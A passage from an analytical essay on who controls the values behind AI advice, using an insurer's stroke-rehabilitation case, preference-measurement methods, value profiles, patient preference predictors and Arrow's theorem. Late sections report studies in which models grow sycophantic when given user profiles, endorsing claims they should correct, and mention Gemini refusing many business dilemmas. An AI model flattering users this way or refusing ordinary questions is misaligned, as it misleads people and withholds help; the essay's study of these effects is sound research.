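Nobody outside the developer can observe this allowance, so Park looked for signs of it in models' answers to 20 business dilemmas. In one, tests at a food factory show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor it or stop and find the source. Park posed each dilemma neutrally, then with added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors, and collected 50 answers each time. The models were GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, from before and after its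 final training.

With neutral prompts, the untuned Llama favoured the option that developers' published values support, such as stopping production, in 10 of the 20 dilemmas. The tuned Llama favoured it in 19, and GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 in all 20. Pressure then reversed that preference in 20 of 30 tests for the untuned Llama, 5 of 57 for the tuned Llama, 15 of 60 for GPT-5-mini and 1 of 60 for Claude Haiku. Neither commercial model reversed on physical safety or honesty. On the welfare of third parties, GPT-5-mini reversed in 7 of 9 tests and Claude Haiku in 1, so a company choosing between these suppliers was also choosing how much its circumstances could affect the advice. Park left out Google's Gemini because it refused to answer so many of the dilemmas.

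The comparison between the two Llama models is the best evidence that training causes the rigidity, because the architecture and prompts were the same. But when the untuned model favoured an option, it chose it only 58% of the time on average, and a preference that weak is easy to overturn. The experiment also does not establish Park's claim that better prompting can't solve the problem, because the prompts put pressure on the models but did not instruct them to recommend the other option. A model that still advises stopping production when the company is short of money may just be giving good advice.

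Direct instructions can have a much larger effect. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec et al., 2026) tested seven models in May 2026: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek v3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview. The researchers wrote 12 political personas into the system prompt, from moderate to extreme, and had each model respond to 70 political statements ten times per persona. Including runs without a persona, this produced 63,700 responses. The persona explained about 88% of the variation on economic questions and 93% on social ones, while the choice of model explained less than 3%. The persona figures are high partly because the personas covered the whole political range. The model figure is more informative, because a model that resisted the personas would have stood out from the others.

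Ticking "strongly agree" in character does little harm, whereas recommending that a factory keep running could hurt someone. The personas also specified what the models should believe, which Park's prompts did not. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, but neither shows how far an insurer's settings could change a model's coverage decisions, so the insurer would have to test that directly.

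The personas also gave only rough control. On economic questions, five of the seven models moved less far left with the most radical left-wing persona than with the next most radical one. Instructions about one subject also affected others, so a setter who wants to change one priority may change several. Models tended to move between a left-wing, progressive position and a right-wing, traditional one, and rarely reached combinations such as left-wing and traditional even when the researchers asked for them.

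Whether a model seems easier to steer one way than another can depend on the measure. On scales from 0 to 100, the most extreme right-wing economic persona moved the models by an average of 52 points, and its left-wing counterpart moved them by 38. Most of the models had started on the left, so they had further to go to reach the right-wing target, and they ended up closer to the left-wing target (8 points away) than to the right-wing one (11 points).

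### No default is neutral

When given no persona, six of the seven models that Bućan and colleagues tested were economically left-wing and socially progressive. The seventh, Grok 4.3, was also socially progressive but slightly to the right on economics. Models also differ in their medical defaults. When the patients in Basu's study stated no preference, GPT-5.2 rated its recommendations 3.5 for aggressiveness on average, compared with 3.0 for DeepSeek-R1 and 2.0 for both Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 was also more aggressive in the heart case (4.0) than in the cancer case (3.0). This difference would complicate proposals for labels that disclose a model's values, because a single figure would hide it.

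The 50 ethical dilemmas give some idea of the values behind such defaults. The researchers labelled each option according to whether it promoted or violated four principles of medical ethics, and worked out from the choices how much weight each decision-maker gave to each principle. The physicians taken together gave 43.7% of the weight to autonomy, or respect for the patient's wishes. GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro gave it only 6.1% to 12.8%. The other eight models were within the range of individual physicians. These percentages depend heavily on the labels. When other physicians relabelled the cases, only six of the 12 models kept the same top priority, although GPT 5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest from the physicians.

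Tuning Llama replaced one set of priorities with another, and Park concludes that neither the untuned nor the tuned version is neutral. Park had both versions rank five groups by priority in eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs. The untuned version put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8% of the time. After tuning, shareholders came first 28% of the time and customers 42%. The weights given to the five groups were almost as unequal as before, with their total distance from equal shares going from 0.316 to 0.300.

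Equal weights would not be neutral either, because many people think that a company owes more to its employees than to its shareholders, or the reverse. A deployer that asks its supplier for an unbiased model is therefore still taking a position, and can only find out what that position is and decide whether to keep it.

### What control of a setting gives its holder

If the insurer deciding whether to pay for a stroke patient's rehabilitation uses ordinary software to apply its threshold, it can work out exactly which patients a lower threshold would add. If it instead tells a language model to be more generous, it will probably get more approvals, but it can't predict how many. It also can't assume that "somewhat generous" will produce results halfway between "strict" and "generous", or that the model's estimates of success will stay the same.

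The insurer can find these things out by running the model on past claims with several versions of the instruction and recording the probabilities separately from the decisions. It would have to repeat these tests whenever the developer updated the model, because an update can change how the model responds to the same instruction.

The patient is in a weaker position because their stated preference has to compete with the insurer's instructions and the developer's training, and they see only one answer to one case. A sentence in that answer about respecting their wishes is poor evidence that the wishes had any effect. If the patient or their doctor has access to the model, they can check better by asking again with the opposite preference and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

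## How a person's preferences become a setting

The stroke patient may know how much he wants to walk unaided again, but that wish has to be expressed as a number for an insurer's software to use it, and as text or stored data for a language model. Someone can ask him to put a value on the outcome, offer him choices between treatments, give him a questionnaire, or infer his priorities from what he has done and written. Because inference requires no effort from him, it is the easiest method to use on a large scale and the hardest for him to check.

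### Asking what an outcome is worth

The simplest method is a rating scale, where a patient scores his condition somewhere between death and perfect health. A score of 7 out of 10 does not show how much risk he would accept to get better. Yu and colleagues describe the method's difficulty with uncertainty as a major challenge.

The *standard gamble* asks what risk of death a patient would accept in return for a chance of full health. Suppose the patient can walk only with a frame and expects to live another ten years. An interviewer asks him to choose between those ten years and an imaginary treatment that gives him ten years in full health with probability *p* and otherwise kills him. The interviewer varies *p* until he has no preference. If that happens at *p* = 0.84, his utility for walking with a frame is 0.84, because full health counts as 1 and death as 0, and 0.84 × 1 + 0.16 × 0 =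 0.84.

The *time trade-off* leaves out the risk of death. The interviewer asks the person how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with the frame. If the person answers seven, his utility is 7/10, or 0.7.

The same man could give both answers without contradicting himself. Suppose he values life with the frame at 0.7 but is cautious, and squares the probability of a good outcome, as in Buchak's theory. He will then be indifferent between the gamble and life with the frame when *p*² = 0.7, or *p* is about 84%, so the gamble measures his caution as well as his view of the frame.

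This difference could decide whether he gets rehabilitation. Over ten years, a full recovery is worth 3 healthy years according to the time trade-off, but 1.6 according to the gamble. If an unsuccessful course counts as a loss of 0.75 healthy years, the threshold rule requires a 20% chance of success with the first figure and about 32% with the second. His chance is 30%, so the insurer would approve the care after the time trade-off interview but refuse it after the gamble interview.

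Both methods are also sensitive to framing. People may respond differently to the same gamble when it is described as an 84% chance of living rather than a 16% chance of dying. Yu and colleagues add that these methods work mostly in controlled studies and can miss what matters to people facing a real decision.

Because individual interviews take so long, analysts commonly use averages from population surveys. *Use of large-scale HRQoL datasets to generate individualised predictions*, a paper about predicting the benefit of surgery, warns that patients' values differ systematically from those of the general population and probably vary considerably from patient to patient. Suppose half of all patients value life with a frame at 0.9 and the other half at 0.5. The average is 0.7, a value no patient holds. Analysts using that average would recommend treating everyone at a 30% chance of success,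 although the first group would need a chance of about 43% for treatment to be worthwhile.

In a *discrete choice experiment*, the patient chooses repeatedly between options instead of stating a valuation, and an analyst works out what weights would explain his choices. For example, he might prefer five sessions a week with a 40% chance of success to three with a 30% chance, but prefer three with a 30% chance to seven with a 40% chance. Ten percentage points are then worth at least two extra sessions a week to him, but fewer than four. The method can measure only the trade-offs that its designer included. If he mostly objects to having a therapist in his home, and this doesn't vary between the options, the weights won't reflect his objection.

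Better measurement does not always lead to a single better treatment for everyone. *Working toward Personalized Intervention Advice* reports that preferences varied so much among patients with fatigue related to breast cancer that no new programme would be best for all of them. It recommends matching patients to existing programmes.

### Value profiles

A questionnaire can also ask about someone's general priorities instead of particular outcomes. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) uses one to produce settings for a language model. The Portrait Values Questionnaire contains 57 short descriptions of people, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how similar each person is to them. The answers give scores for 19 values, such as achievement, security and caring for others. The researchers then subtract each respondent's average from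 their scores, so a positive score means the value matters more to that person than their values do on average.

This subtraction removes information needed for a coverage decision. Someone who cares intensely about everything can have the same profile as someone who cares mildly about everything, and neither profile shows how much money the person would trade for better health. A profile can therefore guide what a model emphasises in its advice, but it can't supply the benefit and harm in the threshold rule.

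The system uses only part of the profile for each question. A second language model first gives every value a relevance score *r* of 0, 0.5 or 1. The software multiplies this by the user's own score *u*, and the two values with the highest products become the targets. Suppose a user asks whether to take a better job at a company that might soon fail:

| Value | User's score *u* | Relevance *r* | Product |
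|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Caring for others | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Achievement | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Security | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

In this invented example, the prompt would include instructions to favour achievement and caring and to give less weight to security. Humility would have no effect, although it is her strongest value.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh also tried two ways of changing the model's internal workings. *Activation steering* adds a pattern of numbers for each target value to the model's internal activity as it writes. *LoRA-DPO* gives the model a small set of extra weights for each value, trained on pairs of answers where only one strongly expresses that value. The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B, 152 profiles from a representative sample of Americans, and dilemmas in which values conflict.

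GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values. The correlation below is 1 if these ratings put the values in the same order as the user does, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. GPT-4o scored the reasoning from 1 to 5.

| What the model received | Correlation with the user's values | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 |
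| Full value profile | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Selected values | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Selected values and activation steering | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Selected values and LoRA-DPO | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Demographic information barely helped, which is a good reason not to use it instead of asking people what they prefer. The selected values also worked better than the full profile, so more information about someone does not necessarily make a model's answers fit them better.

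The evidence from human readers is weaker. When 51 people rated a sample of answers, prompting with selected values raised the ratings for those values by only 0.19 points on a six-point scale. The readers did not rate value expression for the two stronger methods, so the evidence for those gains is one language model's judgement of another. The study also did not try to predict what users would choose, so a high correlation does not mean users would agree with the advice.

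The methods suited some users better than others. With LoRA-DPO and selected values, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.61 depending on the user's top value. It tended to be higher for people who prioritised the welfare of others and lower for those who prioritised power, status, achievement or wealth. The same gap appeared with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a larger commercial model. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that models' cautious, prosocial defaults cause the gap, which would fit Park's argument that training limits what a deployer can get from a model. An ambitious user could therefore fill in the questionnaire as honestly as a charitable one and get advice that reflects her values less well.

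This could affect many ordinary conversations, because in a sample of real chatbot use, about 25% of requests for personal advice involved a conflict between values.

### Predicting the wishes of patients who cannot answer

Sometimes the person can no longer answer questions. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman with severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no advance directive (instructions for her future care), and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted.

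Under the standard of *substituted judgment*, relatives should choose what the patient would have chosen, but they often get this wrong. Earp and colleagues describe relatives' accuracy as only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, say that fewer than 70% of relatives predict correctly in studies with hypothetical cases.

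An earlier proposal, the Patient Preference Predictor, would predict S's wishes from a survey of people with similar demographic characteristics. Critics objected that such a prediction might have nothing to do with her own values or reasons. Earp and colleagues' *personalised patient preference predictor*, or P4, would be a language model fine-tuned on her own emails, blog posts, health records and similar material. It could also learn from questionnaires or choice experiments she completed while she was well. It would estimate which treatment she would want, how certain she would be, and how much she would want her family involved.

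Nobody had built a P4 when it was first proposed. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later prototype, which Starke and Jox, two of the proposal's critics, helped to develop, reached an accuracy of up to 70.6%. The result is encouraging, but the prototype was at best modestly more accurate than relatives. It also used a somewhat different method of machine learning, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well a fine-tuned language model would do.

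One objection is that the predictions would be unstable. Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, argues that a prompt's politeness or wording can change a model's answer, so it is hard to know which answer is the actual prediction. Starke and Jox add that nobody would rely on a relative whose view on life support depended on how a doctor phrased the question. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can test prompts systematically and combine the answers to several wordings, and that framing affects people's answers too.

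Combining answers would make the prediction steadier but not necessarily more accurate, and S can't confirm the prediction. Earp and colleagues therefore suggest testing a P4 on people who can still answer, by comparing its predictions and their relatives' predictions with the choices those people make in hypothetical cases. The comparison would be fair, although people may choose differently when the situation is real.

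A harder problem is that a P4 might present a guess about people in general as knowledge about S. If she never wrote anything relevant to tube feeding, the model could repeat the most common view in its original training data in her style. Earp and colleagues reply that the influence of the original data depends on technical choices, such as the length of fine-tuning, and that only experiments can show how serious the problem is. This is a good answer if her texts contain relevant evidence that the model underweights, but if they contain none, longer training on her holiday emails would not help, because any link between holidays and tube feeding would have to come from other people's data.

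*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) presents this problem as a dilemma. If a patient's texts reveal her wishes, her family should read them directly, and if they don't, the P4's prediction is only a guess. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that would show the family relevant passages word for word, with dates and sources. In one invented case, a patient called Alice has told her family for years that withdrawing life support is a sin, but has recently confided doubts to a friend. A P4 would probably repeat the older view because it appears more often. The search tool would show both views, though it would also expose private messages and leave her family to interpret them.

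The dilemma is slightly oversimplified, because someone's priorities may be spread across hundreds of small decisions, none worth quoting alone, and a model might detect a pattern that a reader would miss. Marchegiani accepts that a P4's accuracy without direct evidence is an empirical question, but argues that the P4 would probably have to be significantly more accurate than the search tool to justify the loss of transparency.

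Tomasz Rzepiński and colleagues raised a different objection, that people also express preferences through gestures and facial expressions, which text does not record. Earp and colleagues agree that this evidence matters, but reply that newer models can learn from video and sound, and that relatives and clinicians can help refine the predictions. Using video and sound works only for patients who have suitable recordings, and collecting these would intrude further on the privacy of patients and their families.

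### Whether preferences are the right thing to measure

Even a perfect measure of preferences could miss what people value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises the *preferentist* approach, which treats preferences as an adequate representation of values and aims to satisfy them. It argues that preferences leave out much of what values mean to people, and that a single utility scale ignores values that people can't compare. The stroke patient might have no idea how many years of life his independence is worth, but a time trade-off interview would still produce a number.

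A preference also comes without its reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes preferences as mere orderings, with A above B and B above C. Earp and colleagues reply to a similar objection to the P4 with the example of a grandfather who wants no treatment if he is in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery. They argue that knowing this would help his family respect his autonomy even if they didn't know his reasons. That is true as long as the circumstances stay the same. But if he was worried about leaving his family with the bill, and his insurer would now pay, he might want the treatment after all. A system that had stored only his preference couldn't take this into account.

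Some preferences are also poor guides to a person's interests. A *misinformed* preference depends on a false belief, for example if the patient refuses rehabilitation because he thinks exercise will cause another stroke. An *adaptive* preference has adjusted to limited options, for example if he says he no longer cares about walking because he has given up hope. *Full-Stack Alignment* argues that excluding these preferences requires a standard from outside them.

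Defenders of preferences can deal well with misinformation by correcting the false belief and asking the patient again, so that the final answer is still his. Adaptation is harder to deal with. If patients rate life with a frame more highly than the public does, they may have resigned themselves to it, or they may know better what it is like. The ratings alone can't show which.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that many of the preference datasets developers use contain largely nonsensical conversations and ask raters to choose the less absurd of two unrealistic replies. A defender of using preference data could accept this criticism and collect better data.

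Defenders can also ask who else would decide what a person really values. An insurer that could disregard the patient's stated preference might refuse his rehabilitation and claim to be serving his deeper values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align AI systems with standards that suit their social roles, negotiated by everyone with a stake in them. That would make it harder for the insurer to invent such values, but a reasonable standard for a medical adviser would surely include asking patients what they want. Preferences would still matter, as evidence that the patient can explain and revise.

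### Who is the author of an inferred setting?

Suppose the stroke patient misses several appointments, and the insurer's system infers that he dislikes intensive treatment and lowers the benefit it assigns to his rehabilitation. He didn't choose this setting, even though it is based on his data. Someone else decided to treat missed appointments as a sign of what he wants, when he may just have had no transport.

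A questionnaire gives users more, but not complete, control over the result. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study, users answered the questions themselves, but the researchers chose the limit of two values and used the same relevance classifier for everyone. The researchers acknowledge that the same situation may raise different values for different people.

Marchegiani describes a disagreement about authorship in the P4 debate. Annoni, another critic, argues that respecting a patient's autonomy requires a preference that the patient expressed through a specific act of self-determination, so an attitude detected in old emails would not be enough. Earp and colleagues reply that a P4 draws on the patient's own recorded words and behaviour, which connects it to their authentic values. This reply shows that the evidence comes from the patient, but not that the patient ever decided it should govern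 their treatment. Marchegiani points out that some messages would meet Annoni's requirement, such as a long exchange in which someone concludes that they want to donate their organs.

People could make inferred settings their own by reviewing them. Earp and colleagues welcome Ballantyne and Style's suggestion that a P4 could draft an advance directive while the patient can still edit and approve it. For other settings, a list of 19 scores would mean little to most people, so they would also need to see what the setting does. The stroke patient could object much more easily to "this profile would refuse a course with a 30% chance of success" than to a low score for some value.

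Poole and Jahanbakhsh think a value profile should be used only with the person's informed, revocable consent, whether the profile comes from a questionnaire or from behaviour. They also warn that it could help others persuade that person. An insurer could use it to word a refusal in the way a patient was most likely to accept. If the patient has never seen the profile, the organisation that inferred and used it is the setter, even if the inference is correct.

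## The case for letting individuals choose, and its limits

If an organisation can infer a patient's preferences and act on them without his knowledge, an obvious remedy is to let him choose the settings himself. One argument for this is that people have authority over their own bodies and plans. Another is that giving everybody the same setting causes problems.

### Authority over one's own treatment

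Bioethicists were making the first argument before chatbots became popular. In *Computer knows best?* (2019), Rosalind McDougall considered Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. She was concerned that the value judgements in such a system might be fixed and covert. This would undermine shared decision-making, the ideal that doctor and patient choose a treatment together. She proposed *value-flexible* AI, which adapts its recommendations to each patient's goals. The argument runs roughly as follows:

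1. A treatment recommendation depends on how much each outcome matters, as well as on how likely it is.
2. Patients live with most of the consequences of their own treatment.
3. People are entitled to decide matters that mainly concern their own bodies and plans, provided they understand the choice.
4. Therefore, a system that recommends a treatment should use the patient's values.

*Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* illustrates the first premise with algorithms that maximise life expectancy when a patient might prefer less pain. Suppose one cancer treatment offers 24 months in constant pain and another offers 18 comfortable months. A system that maximises survival recommends the first. But if a patient thinks a month in pain is worth 60% of a comfortable one, those 24 months are worth only 14.4 comfortable months to her, so she should choose the second.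 The first is better only for people who value a month in pain at more than 75% of a comfortable one. An oncologist knows far more than she does about survival, but has no special knowledge of how much a month in pain is worth to her.

A defender of fixed settings could reply that the system only gives advice, which the patient is free to reject. That is a good reply if she can see what the advice assumes, but otherwise she may believe she is going against the medical evidence when she is only disagreeing with someone else's view of pain. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* suggests that AI could make such assumptions easier to see, because assessing an AI system requires people to state the values they are judging it by, which professionals could previously leave unspoken. Asking for the patient's values isn't enough to make a model value-flexible. In Basu's tests, models acknowledged those values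 every time but changed their recommendations only slightly.

The second premise is sometimes false. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes how clinical teams choose the threshold at which software alerts them about a patient. The team looks at how many alerts each threshold would produce, how many would be correct and how many cases it would catch, then considers what is practical as well as what is accurate. Each false alarm takes up staff time that other patients may need, which is a reason to give patients no say in the threshold, even though this could look paternalistic. A patient who set her own alarm to go off at the slightest sign of trouble could affect other patients' care.

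### Why one setting cannot suit everyone

The second argument does not depend on bodily autonomy, so it also covers ordinary uses of AI models:

1. People legitimately want different things from a model.
2. Any single setting will therefore suit some of them badly.
3. Developers can give people different settings without making anyone worse off.
4. Therefore, people should have their own settings.

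Gârbacea, who defends a version of this argument, adds that no method of combining preferences is neutral. She cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1950. Imagine a developer who wants a rule for turning people's rankings of three or more answers into one overall ranking, whatever the individual rankings happen to be. The rule should meet four conditions:

- *Agreement*: if everyone prefers one answer to another, the overall ranking does too.
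- *Independence*: the overall order of two answers depends only on how people rank those two.
- *Consistency*: if A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A ranks above C.
- *No dictator*: no one person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four. Majority voting, for example, can violate consistency. Suppose three raters rank a brief, a cautious and a detailed answer:

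| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Brief | Cautious | Detailed |
| Ben | Cautious | Detailed | Brief |
| Chloe | Detailed | Brief | Cautious |

Two of the three prefer brief to cautious, two prefer cautious to detailed, and two prefer detailed to brief, so whichever setting is chosen, a majority prefers another.

Awarding 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place avoids circles but violates independence. Suppose three of five raters rank a direct answer first, a cautious one second and a rambling one third, while the other two rank the cautious answer first, the rambling one second and the direct one third. The cautious answer beats the direct one by 7 points to 6. If those two raters move the rambling answer to last place, the direct answer wins by 8 to 7, although no rater has changed their mind about whether the direct answer is better than the cautious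 one.

The general proof shows that any rule meeting the first three conditions must have a dictator. A group is *decisive* if the overall ranking follows its members whenever they agree.

1. Everyone together is a decisive group, because of the agreement condition.
2. If a group can prevail on one pair of answers when everyone else disagrees, it is decisive on every pair. (This also follows from the first three conditions, though showing it takes a few more lines.)
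3. Divide any decisive group in two. Give one half Ana's ranking, the other half Ben's, and everyone outside the group Chloe's. Both halves prefer cautious to detailed, so the overall ranking does too.
4. If the overall ranking also puts brief above detailed, Ana's half has prevailed alone. If it doesn't, consistency requires it to put cautious above brief, and Ben's half has prevailed alone. One of the halves is therefore decisive.
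5. Keep dividing the decisive group in this way, and eventually it contains one person, who is the dictator.

Gârbacea accepts that Arrow's theorem does not apply directly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fits a numerical reward instead of combining rankings. Numbers can represent how strongly people feel, which offers a way round the theorem. But the developer must then decide how one person's strong preference compares with another's. That is also a value judgement, so her claim that no method is neutral seems right.

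It gives less support to individual choice than one might expect. Her example of raters split between direct answers and caveats has only two options, and with two options majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions. The minority objects to having a single winner, and a better voting rule would still produce one. Personalisation avoids this by letting each group have its own answer. It can't do the same for a coverage decision, where the insurer either pays or doesn't.

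The third premise has a similar limit. Gârbacea describes personalisation as a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. This is plausible for length or formality, but not for a setting that determines how much of a shared budget someone receives.

### How much people's wishes differ

Some of the best evidence for the first premise comes from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries described in a few sentences how an AI model should behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) classified the answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, at 49%, followed by friendliness and support (23%), usefulness (22%), politeness (22%) and safety (21%).

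People also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted expert consensus, with sources. Others wanted to see all sides and decide for themselves, and some wanted the facts, however unpopular. A model could satisfy one of these groups and seem evasive or biased to another.

The low percentages probably exaggerate the disagreement, because people who didn't mention politeness may have taken it for granted. Direct conflicts are better evidence of disagreement. Of the 15% who mentioned whether a model should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails, the restrictions on what a model will say or do, 65% wanted them and 23% objected. These figures are approximate, because two people who coded the same sample of answers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49).

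A developer could easily make a model warm for one user and distant for another. Guardrails are different because some protect people other than the user, so a user's dislike of them isn't enough reason to turn them off.

The survey is also weaker evidence that people want to choose the settings themselves. Only 12% asked for any kind of customisation, and some of them just wanted a model to behave differently at work and in storytelling, a distinction the survey question had suggested. About 1% said they did not want a model to adapt to them.

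People may also choose something other than what they say they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found two in which the user had picked the answer with the most factual errors. Though few, these cases illustrate a problem for any system that learns a user's settings from the answers they pick.

### Preferring a model that agrees

Agreement can also affect how good a model seems. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, asked 1,000 people in the UK to talk with GPT-5 for three to five minutes about one of five controversial topics, including higher taxes for the rich and the use of animals in research. They randomly instructed the model to argue for or against a proposition, and to be extroverted or introverted. Participants gave their opinions before and after the conversation and rated the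 model on five-point scales.

The table shows the correlation between participants' initial support for the proposition and their ratings of the model. A negative number means that opponents rated the model higher than supporters did.

| Rating | Model argued for | Model argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.27 | −0.25 |
| Competence | 0.23 | −0.20 |
| Satisfaction | 0.22 | −0.14 |

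People gave higher ratings on every measure to a model that shared their opinion, though the correlations were modest. Matching the model's personality to the participant's did not raise ratings, and introverts trusted the introverted model less than extroverts did.

Participants changed their opinions more after talking to a model that disagreed with them, even though they rated such models as less persuasive. Eder and colleagues suggest that models may be unusually good at persuading people who disagree. Regression to the mean could also explain part of the effect. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, and the experiment had no group that answered twice without talking to a model.

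Each participant used only one version of the model, so the experiment doesn't show which one they would have chosen. But a company that adjusted its settings to maximise satisfaction would probably move each user's model towards that user's opinions. Companies have a commercial reason to do this because personalisation makes customers less likely to switch to a competitor, as Tolety, Mika and colleagues point out in *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment*.

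A model may also become more *sycophantic*, or inclined to go along with the user, just because it has information about them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users, written to invite agreement. They counted cases of *inappropriate agreement*, where a model endorsed or failed to challenge a claim it should have corrected or qualified.

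Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the rise. The rise was only 2.42 points when a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message. Because the users and messages were artificial, these numbers measure how sensitive the models are to a profile, not how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

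*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also linked stored user profiles to more agreement, though not in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model was bad at building the profiles. Tolety and colleagues think sycophancy is almost inevitable if developers simply maximise personalisation with current methods, because users reward agreement. The evidence that users do so is mixed. In three datasets of human comparisons, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people more often preferred the more agreeable answer, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and often when agreement was appropriate. The small effect on Claude 4.6 Opus suggests that a model can use a profile without becoming much more sycophantic.

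Sycophancy matters to the autonomy argument because it can stop people from getting what they want. Suppose the stroke patient weighs success and failure equally, so his threshold is 50%, well above his 30% chance of success. If a model knows that he is hopeful and agrees when he says his chances are better than even, he will accept a course that he would refuse by his own values. His preferences should affect how much weight the model gives to recovery, but not its estimate of how likely recovery is.

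### When a person's values change

A model that avoids flattery still has to decide which of a user's values to follow. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this the *Anchoring Problem*. A personalised adviser that sticks to the values the user started with ("dropping anchor") could trap them in values they have outgrown. One that follows whatever the user says now ("chasing the horizon") could help them abandon, in a weak moment, something they still care about.

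Lang imagines an adviser that keeps one model of the user as they are and another of the person they want to be, and gives advice that would bring the two closer together. Suppose a lapsed vegetarian asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered. The adviser reminds her that she wants to give up meat, and she replies that this isn't her goal. If the adviser misunderstood her from the start, or she has since changed her mind, it should revise its record. If she is giving in to temptation and denying a value she still holds, it should challenge her, but this can be hard to recognise because an excuse can sound just like a change of mind.

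Another, slower effect may be the *value lock-in* that Gârbacea warns of, where a system satisfies people's current preferences so well that they never have a reason to reconsider them.

Lang's solution is *co-reasoning*, in which the user and the adviser must give each other reasons. The adviser asks what has changed and expects a fuller explanation for a sudden, major change than for a small one. It can't overrule the user's decisions, but it can refuse to revise its picture of the user without adequate support. If the conversation doesn't settle the matter, the adviser waits for more evidence.

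Lang recognises that users might defer to such an adviser too readily. A user could accept a false claim about what she values and start to live by it. He replies that advertisers, friends and family already influence people's values, and that designers could make the adviser stick to plain, factual statements by default. That would reduce the risk, but the adviser would still have an unusual kind of influence, because it holds years of personal data and judges whether its user has really changed.

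Co-reasoning seems better suited to giving advice than to controlling decisions. Suppose the stroke patient is three weeks into an exhausting course and says that walking no longer matters enough to him. A model could reasonably remind him what he said at the start and ask whether he has just had a bad day. If it then kept acting on his old preference because it found his explanation too thin, whoever decided how much explanation was enough would control the setting instead of the patient. As Lang notes, people can already revoke consent and revise advance directives because their values change. It would be safer for the new preference to take effect immediately while the model keeps asking questions. The patient might agree in advance to a short delay for choices he couldn't undo.

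### What individuals can reasonably claim

People can misjudge what they want, prefer models that flatter them and change their minds. These are good reasons to show them what a setting does and make it easy to change, but they are not enough to justify letting someone else decide how much pain a cancer patient should accept for six more months of life. Anyone who wanted to make that choice for her would have to show that they understood her interests better than she did, which would be especially hard for an insurer that saves money on the cheaper treatment.

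An individual's claim to choose her own settings is strong because she bears most of the consequences, and it weakens as more of them fall on other people. Even a preference for a model that shares one's opinions could affect public debate if millions of people had it. A more immediate limit is that other people may be paying. The stroke patient should judge how bad the exercise would be, but he should not decide alone how much the therapist's fee counts in setting his threshold if other policyholders are paying it.

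Letting him set the insurer's whole threshold would also give him a reason to exaggerate. If he said a success would be 99 times as good as a failure would be bad, the threshold would fall to 1%, and the insurer would approve almost anything he asked for. He has no such reason when deciding whether to accept care the insurer has already approved, because exaggerating could only commit him to treatment he doesn't want. His autonomy therefore gives him a strong claim to refuse the rehabilitation and to have the insurer use his own view of its benefits and burdens, but it does not by itself entitle him to decide how much of other people's money to spend on it.

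## When one person's setting affects other people

Philosophers and lawyers first debated in detail who should choose a machine's settings in the case of self-driving cars. The stroke patient can refuse rehabilitation because he has authority over his own body, but a passenger's choice of setting can kill a stranger. In the usual example, a car can't stop in time and must either carry straight on, killing several pedestrians, or swerve, killing its passenger.

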